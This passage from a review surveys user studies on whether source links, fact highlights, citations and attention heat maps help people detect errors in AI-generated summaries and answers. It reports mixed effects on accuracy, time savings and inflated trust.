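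In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) had models restate a question with its key facts marked and then mark the same facts in their answers. Readers see the matching facts highlighted. Sixty-three students each judged whether ten answers to arithmetic or reading problems were correct, with two minutes per answer. Some students saw only highlighted answers, and the others saw only answers with the highlights removed.

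The table shows how often participants were right and how long they took. The times for the problems are averages over both correct and wrong answers.

| What participants checked | Accuracy without links | Accuracy with links | Time without links | Time with links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical summaries with false statements | 12.5% | 70% | 2.9 min | 1.8 min |
| Medical summaries that experts had verified | 75% | 90% | about 2 min | about 1 min |
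| Basketball summaries | no difference | no difference | – | 20% less |
| Correct answers to problems | 78.8% | 84.5% | 62 s | 47 s |
| Wrong answers to problems | 72.2% | 54.8% | 62 s | 47 s |

Links saved time in every experiment, but their effect on accuracy ranged from a large improvement to a large loss.

The improvement on false medical summaries is striking, though the questions probably exaggerate it. They required participants to resolve a disagreement between the summary and the note, so participants knew roughly what to look up. A patient reading at home has no such question to direct them to the mistake. (The gain on verified summaries was not statistically significant.)

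In one example, a summary says the doctor requested tests to monitor the patient's blood pressure, and the link leads to a line in the note that begins "Hypertension: Stable". The link helps because it lets the reader see that the passage doesn't support the claim. Clinicians reviewed 159 of the links and judged 129 completely correct and 12 incorrect. Most of the 12 were judged incorrect because the claim in the summary was false.

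Participants' confidence did not reliably reflect their accuracy. Without links, they got seven out of eight questions about the false summaries wrong, yet felt about as confident as they did with links. In the basketball study, links made people 5% more confident without helping them find more errors.

The basketball links were over 99% accurate, and the link on an altered number led to the field the new number came from, so a reader who followed it could have noticed the mistake. But readers can fairly easily look up a number in a table without a link. Searching a medical note is harder for a patient, who may not know that "sore throat and cough" in the summary comes from "rhinopharyngitis" in the note. Links seem likely to improve accuracy most when readers would struggle to find the passage themselves.

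Mani and colleagues built a tool that finds the part of a doctor-patient conversation that supports a sentence in the clinical note. It is closer to the 2021 summariser's pointer because it learned from marked evidence, although it is separate from the model that generates the text. On a sample of 250 sentences, human judges were satisfied with the best version's passages 96% of the time, compared with 65% for BM25, the word-matching method that labelled the 2021 summariser's training data. A pointer trained only to imitate BM25 would therefore probably be much less useful to readers than one trained on evidence marked by people.

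Two clinicians tried the evidence finder on about half of their notes. One estimated that it cut the time to review a note from five minutes to one, and the other that it saved one to two minutes, almost half the review time. Mani and colleagues say this wasn't a rigorous study, and they didn't measure whether the clinicians caught more errors. They also describe statements that no link can fully support, such as "No clubbing or cyanosis" when nobody mentioned either, because the evidence is the whole conversation.

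### When highlights hide a wrong answer

Students were more willing to accept answers when they saw highlights. Without highlights, they accepted 79% of the correct answers and 28% of the wrong ones. With highlights, they accepted 84% and 45%. The gap narrowed from 51 points to 39, so they also became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Individual students varied so much that the small increase for correct answers could easily be chance, but the increase for wrong answers is harder to attribute to chance.

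Nguyen and colleagues estimate that highlights would still improve people's overall accuracy on real datasets, where most answers are correct, as long as the model is right more than about 75% of the time. With a model that is right 90% of the time, students would judge 82% of its answers correctly with highlights and 78% without. But someone who accepted every answer without reading it would score 90%. People check answers to catch the wrong ones, and highlights made the students miss many more of them.

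Highlights may have done harm on the arithmetic problems because a wrong answer can take every number from the question correctly and still go wrong in the steps that combine them. The highlights then confirm only that the numbers are right. In a medical summary, by contrast, a false claim can link to a passage that contradicts it.

A source link can mislead in a similar way when it leads to a passage that resembles the statement without fully supporting it. In the 2021 paper's puppy thread, a link from the advice to tell the vet the puppy's age would lead to an answer that recommends calling a vet but doesn't mention age. A reader might stop there without noticing the omission, but without the link, the same reader might have read through the thread and found no mention of age. Kambhamettu and colleagues warn that incorrect links could make readers overestimate a summary's accuracy.

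A system can also do some of the judging for the reader. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes links that lead from a claim about an online shop's visitors to the steps of the analysis behind it. In each of two experiments, 90 participants rated the accuracy of claims shown with these links, with program code or with no explanation. When every claim was correct, people with links rated the claims as more accurate than people with no explanation did. When the researchers planted errors, people with links rated the false claims as less accurate than either of the other groups did.

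That is the desired pattern, but the second experiment gave participants more than links. The system highlighted each false claim in red, along with the result that contradicted it, and participants saw the evidence panel without having to open it. The experiment is therefore better evidence for an accurate automatic checker that shows its evidence than for links alone.

### Trust in citations that few people check

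A source link can only help a reader find an error if the reader looks at it. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people each asked ChatGPT ten questions of their own and rated their trust in the answers from 1 to 10. The answers had zero, one or five citations. Some participants got citations to web pages found by searching for the answer's text, and others got citations to pages found for somebody else's question.

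Participants checked the citations on only 9.8% of the answers that had them, although they only had to move the mouse over a number to see the web address. Even random citations raised trust, though less than relevant ones did. Five citations raised it no more than one. When participants checked random citations, the answers got an average rating of 7.55, not significantly different from the 7.73 for answers without citations. This suggests that a quick look is enough to remove the trust an irrelevant citation adds. But participants chose which citations to check, and they may have checked the answers they already doubted.

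In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) ran a much larger experiment, with 4,927 people in the United States. Participants read answers from Google's AI search on nine topics, such as gun control and vaccine schedules. Adding reference links made them trust the answers more and more willing to share them, and broken or invented links had the same effect as valid ones. Participants clicked more and spent longer on answers with links, so they weren't ignoring them. Perhaps an invented link looks right until someone opens it and looks for the claim, whereas the address of a random page can look wrong immediately.

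Neither experiment measured whether people accepted false statements. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, came closer to measuring this, and their results are more encouraging. They gave 308 people difficult factual questions along with answers from a fictional assistant. The answers were right or wrong, and came with or without clickable sources and with or without a few sentences of explanation. Sources made people more likely to rely on the assistant when it was right and less likely when it was wrong. Explanations made them more likely to rely on it in both cases. Sources and explanations each made people more confident in their own answers.

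The difference may come from the tasks. Kim's participants had to settle on an answer, which gave them a reason to use the sources, while participants in the other two experiments only had to say how much they trusted a text or whether they would share it. Most everyday reading is probably more like those two experiments, so it would be risky to assume that readers will check a link just because it is there.

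### What readers get from attention displays

Attention displays have had fewer tests with readers. In the best known, *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) assigned 180 people from a university's psychology subject pool to nine groups. Every group saw a neural network's attempts to identify birds in photographs. Five groups also saw heat maps of the parts of each photograph that mattered to the network, three saw other kinds of explanation, and one saw no explanation.

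Participants then predicted which images the network would classify correctly. *Justified positive trust* is the share of the network's correct classifications that a participant expected to be correct. *Justified negative trust* is the share of its mistakes that the participant expected, and *reliance* is proportional to the sum of the two. This is a sensible way to measure trust, because a participant who expected the network to always be right would score perfectly on the first part and zero on the second.

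The groups with heat maps did not differ significantly from the group with no explanation on any of the three scores. Two of the other methods did significantly better than the heat maps. One described which concepts mattered, such as stripes for recognising a zebra, and the other showed what would have to change for the network to give a different answer. Participants rated the heat maps between 1.5 and 2.1 for usefulness on a scale from 0 to 9, and the three alternatives between 6.1 and 7.4.

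However, the heat maps came from methods much like the saliency methods that Bastings and Filippova recommended in place of attention, not from attention weights, and the methods were applied to an image classifier called VGG-16. The experiment is a reason to be cautious about heat maps in general, and it gives no reason to think that readers would do better with saliency than with attention. It also didn't involve generated text, where a reader can compare a statement with a passage.

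In *User Perception of Attention Visualizations* (Carvallo, Parra and colleagues, 2025), five medical experts each sorted 200 research abstracts by type of study, with help from a very accurate transformer. The display highlighted words according to the attention weights in the model's last layer, averaged over heads. The experts gave the highlights average helpfulness ratings between about 1.6 and 2.6 out of 5, depending on the type of article and style of highlighting. They rated the model's stated probability above 4.

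Highlighting with a background colour lowered the experts' ratings of mental effort from 46 out of 100 with plain text to 37, but they found plain text the least frustrating. The study didn't report whether the highlights made the experts more accurate. Averaging the heads of one layer is a crude way to use attention, and AT2's learned weights might have picked out more useful words.

No study seems to have compared source pointers with attention displays on the same text. The experiments with links and those with heat maps differ in their tasks, readers and measures, so the better results for links don't establish that readers would prefer pointers or catch more errors with them than with attention displays. A fair comparison would have four groups of readers check summaries with known errors. For three groups, each sentence would link to a passage chosen by a trained pointer, by weighted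 attention or by a simple word search, and the fourth group would get no links. Some links should be plausible but wrong, because none of the experiments above varied link accuracy and counted the errors readers caught.
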